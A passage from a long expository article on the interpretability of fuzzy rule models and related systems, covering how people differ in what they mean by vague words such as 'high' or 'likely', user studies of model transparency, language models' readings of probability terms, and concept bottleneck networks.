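Two sets of rules can also be equally accurate without agreeing. Suppose each is right about 900 of 1,000 patients. If they make their mistakes on different patients, they disagree about 200 of them, but comparing their accuracies would show no difference. Two sets of rules with different accuracies must disagree somewhere, so a failure is stronger evidence than a pass.

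The result also depends on which patients are in the data. In the version of the fever model with the product and the maximum, the original and simplified rules disagree only in a narrow band above 38.5°C. The band extends to about 38.67°C for a cough of severity 5 and shrinks to nothing as the severity approaches 0 or 10. If a clinic's patients were spread evenly between 36°C and 40°C and over all severities, the two sets of rules would disagree about just under 2% of them. Their accuracies could differ by no more than that, so the model would probably pass. If the patients' temperatures were all between 38.5°C and 38.6°C instead, the rules would disagree about nearly two-thirds of them.

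A simple remedy is to count how often the two rule bases give the same answer. This doesn't require knowing the correct diagnosis, so a designer could test invented patients as well as real ones and look for the regions where the rules disagree. *Crisp complexity of fuzzy classifiers* (2025) takes a related approach to explainability, reducing fuzzy classifiers to rules with sharp boundaries to see how they divide up the possible inputs. For the fever model with the minimum, that would give three temperature ranges. For the version with the product and the maximum, the boundary between cold and flu would change with the severity of the cough, and a designer could see at once that the cough matters.

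Comparing accuracies still has some use. If the simplified rules are as accurate as the original model, the clinic can replace the model with them. Any disagreement between the two about some patients then matters little, because the nurse will be reading the rules that produce the diagnoses.

### Logical readers and real ones

Even a perfect comparison would show only that a model agrees with logic. Mencar and colleagues say the logical view captures co-intension "partially", and a logical reading seems to differ widely from a person's understanding in at least three ways.

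Readers draw inferences from what a writer chooses to mention. A logical reader of the two flu rules ignores the cough, but a doctor might wonder why both rules mention it if it is irrelevant, and suspect that it affects the diagnosis in some way the rules don't state. In the product version, the cough does affect the diagnosis, as this doctor would suspect.

"If" also has more meanings than the logical view suggests. *Fuzzy Implicative Rules* (Fernandez-Peralta, 2025) separates rules that express a logical conditional from rules that express the co-occurrence of a condition and a conclusion, and studies which properties the operators need on the conditional reading. As a conditional, "if temperature is high, then flu" rules out patients with a high temperature and no flu, but allows flu without a high temperature. If the rule instead expresses co-occurrence, it means that high temperatures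 and flu occur together, which is equally true in either order. A doctor who has learned about flu from patients may well mean the second, and different laws would then be the right ones to test.

Which of these readings people adopt is an empirical question, and criteria that seem sensible to researchers can turn out to matter less to readers. In a user study, Pontoizeau and colleagues found this for some of the interpretability criteria they took from the literature.

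The third gap is that the test can't detect a wrong label, because in the truth table "high" is only a symbol that differs from "raised". The test would miss the swap of "raised" and "high", because the algorithm merges the same pair of rules under their new names. It would also miss the upward shift of 2°C, because the shifted model and its simplified version give the same result for every patient when "and" is the minimum.

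## Surveys of what people mean by the same words

A model with a wrong label can pass every test that uses only logic, so a designer can only catch the error by finding out what the word means to people. Psychologists have studied words for probability, such as "likely" and "possible", for more than half a century, and have found that people differ a good deal in what they mean by them. Alonso and Mencar assume instead that everyone who speaks a language shares the meanings of its words, in which case interviews with two or three nurses would be enough to establish what "high" means for a whole hospital.

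### Measuring one person's meaning

Researchers can elicit a membership function by having people compare examples. Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986), in *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*, used pictures of spinners, which are discs with two coloured sectors and an imaginary pointer. The size of a sector shows a probability without numbers. In one task, participants judged which of two probabilities a word described better, and by how much. In another, they judged which of two words better described a single probability.

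Rapoport, Wallsten and Cox (1987), in *Direct and Indirect Scaling of Membership Functions of Probability Phrases*, explain how to turn the first kind of judgement into a membership function. Participants see a phrase above two spinners and move an arrow towards the spinner that the phrase describes better. For a given spinner, R is the arrow's position, from 0 if the phrase describes the other spinner far better to 1 if it describes this one far better, with 0.5 as a tie. The difference between the spinners is D = 2R − 1, and a spinner's score is the average of its D values.

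Suppose a nurse compares three spinners for the word "likely":

| Spinner | Against 50% | Against 70% | Against 90% | Average | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −0.6 | −0.8 | −0.47 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.6 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |

The last column shows the averages after shifting them up so that the lowest is 0, then dividing them so that the highest is 1. These end points are conventions. The nurse told us that "likely" fits 50% worst of the three, but she may still think it fits a little.

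A researcher can also ask people directly how well a phrase fits one spinner. Rapoport and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Norwich and Turksen used direct ratings for another word, asking people to rate the tallness of a life-sized wooden man whose height could change. When Rapoport and colleagues used both direct ratings and comparisons with the same people, the direct ratings tended to give higher degrees of membership. The direct-rating curve lay above the comparison curve in 52 of 100 cases and below it in only about a dozen. The two curves usually had the same shape, and the comparison curves agreed slightly better with a separate ranking of the spinners. Even one person's membership function therefore depends partly on how researchers ask for it.

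However, the functions capture something about how people judge words. Wallsten and colleagues found that those from their first task satisfactorily predicted the answers to the second.

### How far people differ

In the 1986 experiments, differences between individuals were "large but stable". In the 1987 study, 20 graduate students at one American university, all native speakers of English, did the same tasks in two sessions, generally a day or two apart. The average correlation between a person's answers in the two sessions was 0.86 for both methods, so carelessness doesn't explain why one student's answers differed from another's.

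The curves also differed in shape. Of the 40 curves for "probable" and "likely", 17 rose all the way to a probability of 95%, and 20 peaked and then fell. Someone with a rising curve for "likely" thought the word fit 95% better than any other probability shown, while someone with a peaked curve thought 95% was too high for the word to fit well. The 40 curves for "possible" varied more: 22 peaked, 6 rose, 3 fell and 9 had no sensible pattern.

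Rapoport and colleagues call it meaningless to average such curves across people. If one student's curve for "possible" rises steadily from 0 to 1 and another's falls steadily from 1 to 0, their average is 0.5 everywhere. That would mean "possible" fits every probability equally well, which neither student believes.

Averages can still be very consistent from one survey to the next. *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions* (1989) covers 18 expressions and three ways of asking about them. The three methods gave highly consistent results, which also agreed with other research. "Probable" and "likely" had the same numerical meaning, although individual readings of "likely" ranged from 50% to 95%. A designer can learn something about a population from a reproducible average, but much less about how an individual nurse will read a word on a screen.

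Zadeh's formula for "very" raises each degree of membership to a power, so that squaring, for example, turns 0.5 into 0.25. The formula described the effect of "very" for only seven of the students, and no available formula described "rather". An interviewer would therefore do better to ask about "very hot" separately than to follow Balázs and Kóczy's suggestion of producing it by formula from what a user means by "hot" and "very".

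### A band instead of a line

Jerry Mendel, an engineer who works on fuzzy systems, proposes a way to represent people's disagreement about a word in *Computing with words and its relationships with fuzzistics* (2007). He models the word by an interval type-2 fuzzy set, which gives each value a range of degrees of membership instead of a single degree. On a graph, these ranges form a band, which he calls the footprint of uncertainty.

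In slides on an IEEE website, Mendel says that modeling a word by an ordinary fuzzy set is scientifically incorrect, because words mean different things to different people, while the set is totally certain once someone has specified its parameters. This is a fair objection to using one function for a whole group, but a weaker one to using a function for one person, since the students in the spinner experiments gave much the same answers in both sessions.

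Mendel describes two ways to collect the data. Each person can draw a band, but only people who know about fuzzy sets can do that. Alternatively, each person gives two numbers, for where the word starts and stops applying. On InformIT, a website for computing professionals, his example is a survey that asks 100 men and women to mark the ends of "some eye contact" on a scale from 0 to 10. Liu and Mendel (2008), in *Encoding Words Into Interval Type-2 Fuzzy Sets Using an Interval Approach*, turn such answers into a band in roughly four steps:

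1. Collect an interval for the word from each person.
2. Remove unusable answers and outliers.
3. Convert each remaining interval into an ordinary membership function.
4. Combine these functions into a band that covers them all.

Suppose three nurses say where a "high temperature" begins and ends on a scale from 35°C to 42°C. Ana answers 37.5 to 42, Ben 38 to 42, and Carla 38.5 to 42. We keep all three answers. Each interval reaches the top of the scale, so each function should rise and then stay at 1. Liu and Mendel calculate the slopes from statistics of the intervals. To keep the arithmetic short, let each function rise from 0 to 1 over the one degree centred on the nurse's lower limit:

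| Temperature | Ana | Ben | Carla | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37°C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 37.5°C | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 38°C | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 38.5°C | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 39°C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Carla's function is the same as the fever model's, so the model's "high" lies inside the band at every temperature. Yet at 38.3°C the model outputs "cold", while Ana and Ben would expect "flu" because their degrees for "high" are 1 and 0.8. A function can also stay inside the band without matching anyone's, such as one that reaches 1 at 38°C, falls to 0.5 at 38.5°C and rises back to 1 at 39°C. No nurse thinks a temperature becomes less high as it rises.

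The second step risks making a word's meaning look more certain than it is. If the designer discarded Ana's answer as an outlier, the band at 38.3°C would shrink from 0.3–1 to 0.3–0.8, but Ana would still read the rules in her own way.

The band also doesn't record how many people hold each view. McCulloch, Ellerby and Wagner compare Mendel's method with the Interval Agreement Approach, which rests on different assumptions. In the simplest form of the Interval Agreement Approach, the degree at each value is the share of intervals that contain it. 38.3°C lies in Ana's and Ben's intervals but not Carla's, so it is "high" to degree 2/3. That figure is useful, but it measures what share of people would apply the word, not how well the word fits.

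### Climate reports and weather forecasts

Such disagreements also occur outside the laboratory. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, used seven expressions of probability in its 2007 report and published a numerical range to define each one.

The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested whether readers understood the probability terms in reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as the IPCC defines them. According to the environmental news site Dialogue Earth, they asked 223 volunteers to read sentences from the reports, including one that said hot extremes and heat waves would "very likely" become more frequent. They later ran a larger study with samples from 24 countries. The IPCC defines "very likely" as a probability above 90%, but Fordham University, where Budescu works, reports that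 only a small minority read it that way and the vast majority took it to mean around 70%.

Printing numbers beside the words made readers considerably more likely to interpret them as the panel intended, and twice as likely for the most extreme words. If the original rate was low, doubling it can still leave many readers outside the intended range. Readers' beliefs may also explain some of the gap, since a person who doubts that heat waves will become more frequent may give a low number whatever word the sentence contains. Budescu (2016) recommended that the IPCC give every word a default range and let authors narrow it where the data allow, for example by writing "likely (65%–75%)" when the default is 60% to 85%.

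The climate studies compare experts with the public, so they don't show whether people in the same job understand one another better. In *Human Variation and Lexical Choice*, Reiter and Sripada (2002) found strong evidence from weather forecasts for offshore oil rigs against the assumption, common in research on computer-generated text, that a community uses each word with one fixed meaning.

In *Learning the Meaning and Usage of Time Phrases from a Parallel Text-Data Corpus*, Reiter and Sripada studied what forecasters meant by time phrases without asking anyone for a definition. They had 1,119 forecasts by five professional meteorologists and the simulated weather data each forecaster had consulted. If a forecast predicted a north-westerly wind "by evening", they looked for the time at which the data contained such a wind. They matched 2,539 phrases to times in this way.

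One forecaster used "by evening" to mean midnight in 80 of 91 cases. Another used it to mean 6 p.m. in 27 of 34 cases and midnight in only 5. A third split his uses almost evenly among midnight, 6 p.m. and 9 p.m., so even a single writer didn't always use the phrase for one clear time. But the four forecasters who regularly wrote "by midday" all used it mainly to mean noon.

When Reiter and Sripada tried the matching on phrases with an obvious meaning, such as "by midnight", it found the expected time in only 86% of cases. The 14% error rate is much too small to explain why one forecaster usually meant midnight and another usually meant 6 p.m. Five people are too few to show how common such differences are, but they do show that people in the same profession can mean different things by the same phrase.

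Arria's *Choosing Words to Clearly Describe Data*, a blog post by one of the researchers, gives an example of how readers could misunderstand a forecast. If a forecaster writes that strong winds will arrive "by evening" and means 6 p.m., a rig crew who take it to mean midnight might plan to unload a supply boat at 9 p.m. The researchers recommended that software choose words that most people interpret in the same way, such as "by midnight". Reiter, Sripada and colleagues (2005) report in *Choosing Words in Computer-Generated Weather Forecasts* that forecast users preferred texts with more consistent wording. This is some evidence for the method, though readers can prefer a text without understanding it better.

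### Putting the same words to language models

Language models also use words such as "likely" and "unlikely", and researchers have begun to study how the models interpret these words. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models on statements about which another speaker had expressed uncertainty. Seven of the ten assigned probabilities to the speaker's words much as people did. But the models' probabilities depended far more than people's on whether the statement was actually true, so a model could interpret "probably" differently in a true statement than in a false one.

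Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, removed the statements and asked about the words alone. They put eleven expressions to 19 models and requested a number from 0 to 100, ten times for each word. The models were:

- **Anthropic:** Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5
- **OpenAI:** GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and its mini version, GPT-5 and its successors 5.1, 5.2, 5.4 and 5.5, the mini and nano versions of GPT-5.4, and GPT-OSS-20B
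- **Other developers:** Gemma4 8B and 26B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-14B

For comparison, they used averages that Mosteller and Youtz had compiled from 20 studies of people. On average, the models ranked the words in the same order as people did. Their numbers were close to people's for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", and somewhat higher for the other words. There was weak evidence that the gap was larger for negative words such as "unlikely".

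The models also used "likely" and "unlikely" more symmetrically than people did. If the two words were exact opposites, their numbers would add up to 100. People's averages add up to 85 and the models' to about 96. A designer who computes "unlikely" by subtracting the degree of "likely" from 1 would be closer to the models' usage than to people's.

The largest gap was for "possible", where the models averaged about 51 and people 37. This gap is easy to overstate because, according to Petridis and colleagues, people divide over the word, with some giving a number near zero and others a number near fifty. The human average of 37 may therefore describe few people, and a model that answers 51 agrees quite well with the second group.

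Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model was consistent with itself. They gave it a number, asked for a word that described it, and later asked what number that word represented. GPT-5.5's answers were off by 4.5 points on average, and Claude Opus 4.5's by 6.6. GPT-5.4-nano, Qwen-14B, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B were off by more than 25 points on average, which is the error of a program that always answers 50. Mistral-7B's errors were no smaller than chance could explain.

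Petridis and colleagues suggest that people who read "side effects are unlikely" in a model's answer will take the risk to be lower than the model's estimate, because models attach higher numbers to "unlikely" than people do. This assumes that a model uses "unlikely" for roughly the same probabilities it gives when asked what the word means. The assumption is reasonable for the more consistent models but not for the four that failed the round trip. The survey also used only one wording for each type of question, and its human figures come from studies much older than the models.

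### Whose meaning to match

Since people differ in what they mean by a word, a designer has to choose whose meaning a model should match. Matching one person is the most faithful choice, and the spinner experiments suggest that a person's meanings are stable enough for this, at least over a few days. It is also laborious, since comparing six values in pairs takes 15 judgements per word, or 75 per nurse for the fever model's five terms.

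Personal vocabularies also cause misunderstandings between people. If the software described a patient's temperature of 38.3°C in each nurse's own terms, Ana would read "high" and Carla would read "raised". At a handover, they might think they were discussing different patients.

A designer might prefer to match how a profession uses a word, but the example of the forecasters shows that colleagues' meanings need checking too. An average is a reasonable compromise if everyone's curve has the same shape and differs only in position. The average of the three nurses' lower limits is 38°C, which matches Ben's limit exactly and is half a degree off Ana's and Carla's. An average would be close to useless for a word like "possible", whose curve rises for some people and falls for others.

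The remaining option is to define a term by a range. A survey article from the CIA proposes defining "probably" as odds of 6 to 8 out of 10 if two-thirds of the people who use the word feel that it means this. The proposal is practical, but up to a third of readers would still have to learn a new meaning. A range can also leave a model without an answer. With a severe cough at 38.3°C, the nurses' range supports flu to a degree between 0.3 and 1, and the fever model supports cold to degree 0.7, so neither diagnosis is clearly better supported. To print one diagnosis, the software would have to reduce the range to a single number, which would hide the nurses' disagreement.

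For a system that many people share, the forecasts and climate reports suggest it would be easier to use words on which readers already agree and print numbers beside the rest. In the fever model, "normal" might need no explanation, but "high" should probably appear with the temperatures it covers.

### What people say and what they do

Most of these surveys record what people say a word means when a researcher asks, but people may use the word differently at work. The forecaster who wrote "by evening" for three different times might have named only one of them in an interview. Reiter and Sripada avoided this problem by inferring meanings from forecasts written for real customers. However, their method shows only what the writers meant, and a crew reading the forecast on a rig could have understood something else.

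Wallsten and colleagues checked their functions against a second set of judgements, which is better than relying on a single answer. But both sets concerned spinners, in the same experiment, with nothing at stake. Rapoport and colleagues, who deliberately kept the context fixed, point out that meanings depend on it. Whether a 20% chance counts as "unlikely" probably depends on whether the outcome is good or bad. Likewise, a nurse who rates "high temperature" at a desk may use a different threshold for a newborn or for a patient who has just had chemotherapy. To find out, a designer would have to ask her about those patients separately or check which ones she describes in practice as having a high temperature.

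## Experiments with people who read models

A nurse who reads the fever model's rules may feel that she understands the model, be able to predict its diagnoses, or notice when a diagnosis is wrong. Any of these can happen without the others. Suppose a programmer has moved every temperature term up by 2°C. The rules look clear to the nurse, so she feels that she understands them. She predicts flu for a patient at 39°C, but the model outputs "healthy". She recognizes this as a mistake because she has nursed people with fevers, even though she has misunderstood the model.

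The argument for co-intension is mainly about prediction, because someone who takes a model's words in the wrong sense should mispredict some of its outputs. Researchers can measure prediction directly by hiding the output and asking people to guess it. In fuzzy modelling they have also asked people how interpretable a model seems, which comes closer to measuring whether people feel they understand it.

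### Which fuzzy models seem interpretable

Pontoizeau and colleagues built FuzzIC, a tool that computes a range of interpretability criteria from the literature for a given fuzzy rule base. In their user study of these criteria, some captured properties that significantly improved interpretability in practical applications, while others had less influence than expected. These results can help designers avoid giving up accuracy to satisfy a constraint that makes little difference to users.

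The result is weaker evidence about shared meaning. A program that works only from a rule base can count the rules and measure how much the fuzzy sets overlap, but it can't check whether the words mean the same thing to a reader as they do in the model.

In *Looking for a good fuzzy system interpretability index*, Alonso, Magdalena and González-Rodríguez (2009) reported an earlier web poll that evaluated the most widely used interpretability indices. The answers varied so much that they seemed at first to have nothing in common, but a careful comparison revealed some user profiles. The researchers concluded that a single numerical index would not be widely accepted and that an index should adapt to the problem and the user's criteria. *Combining user's preferences and quality criteria into a new index* builds on this idea with an index meant to guide the design of fuzzy systems.

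Surveys of word meaning found that people disagree about what words mean, and the poll suggests that they also disagree about what makes a model easy to understand. Two nurses may differ over where "high" begins, and over whether a model with few rules or one with familiar words is easier to understand. Like FuzzIC, the poll also suggests that researchers' criteria are an unreliable guide to what users think.

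*Interpretability and Complexity of Design in the Creation of Fuzzy Logic Systems* (Razak, Garibaldi and colleagues, 2019) reports that participants in the 2009 poll were more confident ranking systems than giving them numerical scores. The 2019 study therefore asked 25 fuzzy systems practitioners at a 2017 conference in Naples to rank designs for classifying iris flowers. A printed card showed each design's structure, membership functions and rules.

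A flat design puts all four flower measurements into one set of rules. A hierarchical design splits the work among smaller systems and passes results between them. In the parallel version, two small systems work side by side and a third combines their results, while in the serial version each system passes its result to the next. The participants ranked the three designs twice, first with two terms per measurement and then with three:

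| Design | Terms per measurement | Rules | Ranked most interpretable | Ranked least interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 2 | 16 | 5 | 12 |
| Parallel | 2 | 12 | 19 | 2 |
| Serial | 2 | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| Flat | 3 | 81 | 5 | 15 |
| Parallel | 3 | 27 | 18 | 3 |
| Serial | 3 | 27 | 4 | 10 |

(Some columns add up to more than 25, presumably because of ties.)

Most practitioners ranked the parallel design first, although the serial design has the same number of rules. With two terms, they ranked the serial design slightly below the flat one, which has more rules. The number of rules therefore doesn't explain these rankings. Intermediate results may be part of the reason. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) argues that breaking a theory into parts makes it more comprehensible only if the intermediate concepts mean something to the user, and a result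 that passes through two systems on its way to the output may be hard to name. This explanation is a guess, because the practitioners gave only rankings.

All 25 participants were experts who design such systems, and none had to predict how a flower would be classified. A parallel design could look clean to an engineer and still mislead a botanist. Researchers still lack clear guidelines for validating explanations with people, according to *How to Evaluate Fuzzy Linguistic Summaries and Fuzzy Association Rules?*, which describes a pilot user study on monitoring bipolar disorder and depression.

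### Showing or hiding the coefficients

The best evidence on whether it helps people to see a model's parameters comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), which reports four experiments with 3,800 people in the United States, recruited through the online labour market Amazon Mechanical Turk. The participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a linear regression model, which adds up a fixed amount for each unit of each feature. The researchers registered their hypotheses before each experiment.

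In the first experiment, 1,250 people took part in five groups. Four groups each had a model that used either two features (bathrooms and square footage) or eight, with its coefficients either visible or hidden. The fifth group had no model. Everyone saw the same apartments with all eight features listed, and the two models gave the same rounded predictions for nearly all of them. Any difference between the four groups must therefore come from how the researchers presented the model.

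For each test apartment, participants first guessed what the model would predict. Then they saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. These answers separately measure how well people could predict the model's output, how willing they were to follow it, and whether they caught its mistakes on two odd apartments at the end.

People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model predicted its output best, by a wide margin. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, so they could work out that an extra bathroom and another 100 square feet would raise the price by $450,000. But people who saw the coefficients of the eight-feature model made larger errors on average than any other group, including those who saw no coefficients. The researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the data, but it also appeared in the second experiment,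 in which 750 new participants saw prices scaled down to typical American levels.

These results support only part of the case for parameter exposure. Seeing two numbers helps people a great deal with prediction. Eight numbers still fit easily on a screen, but they seem to be worse than none for people who have to use them quickly. Many fitted fuzzy models have far more than eight.

On ordinary apartments, people who saw the simple model's coefficients followed its predictions no more closely than people given the eight-feature model with hidden coefficients followed that model's. Following the simple model more closely would have improved their estimates, since it was more accurate on average than the people who adjusted its answers.

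In the third experiment, 1,000 people gave an estimate before they met the model and could revise it afterwards. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues then calculated the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and ends at $900,000 gives the prediction a weight of 0.5. This weight did not differ significantly between the two groups either. It also did not matter whether advice from a model with hidden coefficients carried the label "Model" or "Human Expert", although the two labels mean very different things.

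The most surprising results concern how well people noticed the model's mistakes. One of the odd apartments had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so it priced this apartment $700,000 above one of the same size with a single bathroom. Most buyers would not pay that much for bathrooms they don't need. In both the first and the second experiment, people who could see the model's coefficients corrected this prediction less than people who could not.

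Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two causes. The numbers may distract people from the apartment, and people who can work out the model's prediction may keep their own estimates too close to it when it is too high. People who could not see the coefficients apparently assumed that the model would account for the strange layout, so they guessed a lower prediction than it made. This misunderstanding may have helped them reach a better estimate of the price.

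The remaining experiments fit this explanation. When people estimated the price before seeing the model, visible coefficients no longer made them worse at correcting the model. In the fourth experiment, with 800 people, half the participants saw a message saying that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Visible coefficients again made people worse at correcting the model if they didn't see the message. The difference was not significant among those who did, though a smaller effect may have remained for the more unusual of two odd apartments (p = 0.10).

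Participants' stated confidence in a model was a poor indicator of how they used it. In the first experiment, people who saw the simple model's coefficients rated their confidence that it was right a quarter of a point higher, on a five-point scale, than people who had the complex model with hidden coefficients. But they did not follow the model more closely, and the difference in confidence was not significant in the second experiment.

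The experiments keep shared meaning constant, because all participants knew what a bathroom was whether or not they saw its coefficient. They therefore test the effect of adding numbers to words that people already understand. Words and numbers together were enough for people to predict a very small model's output, but not to catch its errors. Co-intension doesn't guarantee that people will catch errors, since a reader can understand every term in a bad pricing formula and still trust it.

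Even familiar words may have caused trouble in the eight-feature model. The model gave the total number of rooms a negative weight because apartments with more rooms also tend to have more bedrooms. The researchers think this may have confused people or looked like a mistake. A reader would expect another room to raise the price and, as in Lipton's vaccination example, could misread the weight despite knowing what the term means.

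The participants were laypeople working on one kind of model in one domain, so experts with more time might use the coefficients better. Exposure to a model may also change how readers think. In a pilot version of the third experiment, people who saw the simple model's coefficients began to give first estimates closer to its predictions before they had seen those predictions. They seem to have learned the model's price for a bathroom and adjusted their own judgement to match.

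### Family words and arbitrary symbols

An experiment with logic programs comes closer to testing the words themselves. A logic program uses rules to define relations, which are called predicates. In *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?*, Schmid, Zeller and colleagues gave students programs that defined family relations, and changed the names of the relations but not the structure of the rules.

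For example, one program defines the relation p with two rules. X is p of Y if X is the father of Y's father, or if X is the father of Y's mother. The reader can work out that p means "grandfather". In the other version, "father" becomes "q1" and "mother" becomes "q2". The students could still see which people stood in the relations q1 and q2, so they had all the information they needed to answer correctly.

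The participants were 78 cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück who had all taken at least one course in Prolog, a logic programming language. Each student worked through definitions of grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor, in that order, and answered seven questions about each, on whether the relation held between two people or which people it held for. These questions test prediction, because a student has to work out what the program would return.

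Schmid and colleagues also tested invented predicates, which are extra relations that a learning algorithm introduces to shorten a program. An invented relation for "parent" cuts the definition of great-grandparent from eight rules, one for each combination of fathers and mothers over three generations, to three. The study varied the names of the relations that the program started from, but the invented relation was always called "p1".

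On average, students who read "father" and "mother" scored higher on all four problems than students who read the arbitrary names. The difference was statistically significant only for grandfather, at an estimated 1.55 of the seven questions (p = 0.03). For great-grandparent it was 1.12 questions (p = 0.069). For ancestor, the highest-scoring group had read the arbitrary names. *On Cognitive Preferences* also reports that meaningful names did not consistently shorten answer times.

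Familiar words seem to help, but only a little and not always. The students were split into four groups by the names they saw and when they had to name the relation, so each group was small and the study could easily have missed moderate effects. Training also matters. In a pilot study at Imperial College London, 13 of 16 computer science students with a strong background in logic answered every question correctly, whichever names they saw. A definition in arbitrary symbols was nearly always enough for them, as defenders of stipulation would expect, but it was less reliable for the less experienced students in Osnabrück.

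Students who read "father" and "mother" in the rules also saw a family tree, while the others saw an abstract tree. Students already know facts about families, such as that nobody is his own grandfather and that grandparents belong to an earlier generation. Some of the benefit may therefore come from reasoning about a family rather than from the two words in the rules.

### When readers supply the name

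The students also had to say what p meant, either before or after they answered the questions. Their answers give some evidence about co-intension, because a student who writes "grandfather" for a relation that covers grandmothers too means something narrower by p than the program does. The table gives the average score out of seven, with the number of students in brackets:

| Relation | Correct name | Incorrect name | No name |
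|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 6.68 (28) | 5.15 (46) | 4.75 (4) |
| Grandparent | 6.56 (50) | 5.04 (23) | 3.40 (5) |
| Great-grandparent | 6.76 (54) | 5.78 (18) | 3.00 (6) |
| Ancestor | 5.75 (32) | 3.08 (39) | 2.86 (7) |

In every case, students who gave a correct name answered more questions correctly. The effect was largest for ancestor, where incorrect names tended to be too general, such as "related". Someone who reads p as "related" will expect it to hold between cousins, but the program will return false. For grandparent, incorrect names were often too narrow, such as "grandson" or "grandfather". Students who gave these names still answered about five questions correctly, so a partly wrong meaning was often enough to answer correctly.

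These figures don't show that having the right meaning caused the better answers. A student who is good at logic will probably get both the name of the relation and the answers right. If finding a name were the cause, students who had to name the relation first should have done better, but in general they did not. However, about a third of the London students made notes on their papers, and some of these notes show that students named the relations, unprompted, before answering. These students apparently found it easier to think with a word than with a symbol.

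Language models can now supply such names automatically. *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (2025) notes that learning systems typically leave the predicates they invent unnamed, which may make long programs hard to understand and reuse. It reports that language models gave suitable names in most of the cases tested, without being given examples. This would let a designer replace "p1" with "parent" with almost no effort.

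A familiar name can mislead readers. A reader who sees "p1" has to look up its definition, but one who sees "parent" will probably trust the word. If the relation covers only mothers, she will predict wrongly about every father. People in Osnabrück made similar errors when they named the relations themselves, so it would be useful to know how much harm an incorrect name does when the program already contains it.

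### Varying the match itself

None of these experiments varies how well a user's understanding of a term matches its meaning in the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues changed the number of features and whether people could see the coefficients. Schmid and colleagues compared words that had their usual meanings with symbols that had no earlier meaning, so no student read a program with a misleading word, such as "father" used to mean mother. Testing the main claim about co-intension, that a mismatch makes readers mispredict a model, therefore requires a different experiment.

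A researcher could build such an experiment around the fever model. Each nurse would first compare temperatures in pairs to show what she means by "normal", "raised" and "high". The software would turn her answers into membership functions and build a model from them with the usual four rules. Some nurses, chosen at random, would then read the model built on their own meanings, and the others would read one built on a colleague's. Both groups would read the same set of models, so differences between the models could not explain why one group predicted better.

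For example, Ana's and Carla's meanings of "high" differ by one degree. If both read Ana's model, Ana would correctly predict flu for a patient at 38.2°C, but Carla would expect a cold. Both would predict flu at 40°C, so the test would need many patients between 37°C and 39°C.

A third group would read the terms as T1, T2 and T3, and half of each group would see the temperatures that each term covers. This would test whether a printed definition is all a careful reader needs. If it is, nurses with a colleague's model should predict as well as those with their own once they see the temperatures. If the ordinary sense of "high" interferes, they should still do worse than nurses with their own model, and perhaps worse than those who read T3. Repeating the test at the end of a long shift would show whether tired people return to their usual meanings.

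The nurses might use their medical knowledge to guess the diagnosis without using the rules, which would spoil the test of prediction. The researcher could avoid this by replacing the illnesses with three waiting rooms and asking where the model would send each patient. To test whether nurses catch mistakes, she would restore the illnesses and include a patient at 36°C with the worst possible cough, whom the model classifies as healthy because its rule for normal temperatures does not use the cough. It would be useful to compare the nurses with data scientists who analyse the errors of fuzzy decision trees, the group Fernández, Gámez and colleagues chose in *A User Study on the Utility of Context-aware Explanations*.

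Before learning which of her predictions were right, each nurse would also rate how well she understood the model. A nurse given a colleague's model might well rate it the same as she would her own, because the rules would be worded identically. If her predictions were still worse, asking users whether they understand a model would not be a reliable way to check its labels.

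## Do concept labels in neural networks mean what they say

Anyone can compare a nurse's use of "high" with the fever model's definition, because that definition is a one-line formula. A neural network uses many weights learned from examples to compute thousands of internal values that have no stated definition. Researchers attach human words to some of these values. A concept label, such as "fur" in a network that recognises animals, leads people to expect that the value depends only on whether fur is present.

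### Named concepts between input and output

Concept bottleneck models are neural networks with named concepts built in. The first stage turns an input, such as an X-ray, into scores for a fixed list of concepts, such as "bone spurs present". The second stage computes the output from those scores alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), which made the design popular, reported that these models predicted outputs about as well as ordinary networks and also predicted the concepts well. A doctor who sees that the network has missed a bone spur can correct that score and let the second stage recompute the output. In the paper's tests, such corrections made the models substantially more accurate.

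*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) lists three ways to train the two stages. In joint training, they learn together. In sequential training, the first stage learns the concepts, then the second learns from the first stage's scores. In independent training, the second stage learns from the true concepts recorded by annotators, and receives the first stage's scores only when someone uses the finished model. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) describes these scores as probabilities.

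The second stage is usually a weighted sum, so people can read each weight beside its concept. This resembles a fuzzy model, with words on one level and functions on another. But the function behind "fur" is an entire neural network, and almost nobody could understand it by reading its parameters.

### A correct score with extra information in its decimals

*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) discusses a network that has to tell cats from dogs using only the concepts "tail" and "fur". Cats and dogs normally have both, so the true concepts are useless for the task. The network can still do better than chance through what researchers call concept leakage, where its concept scores carry other information.

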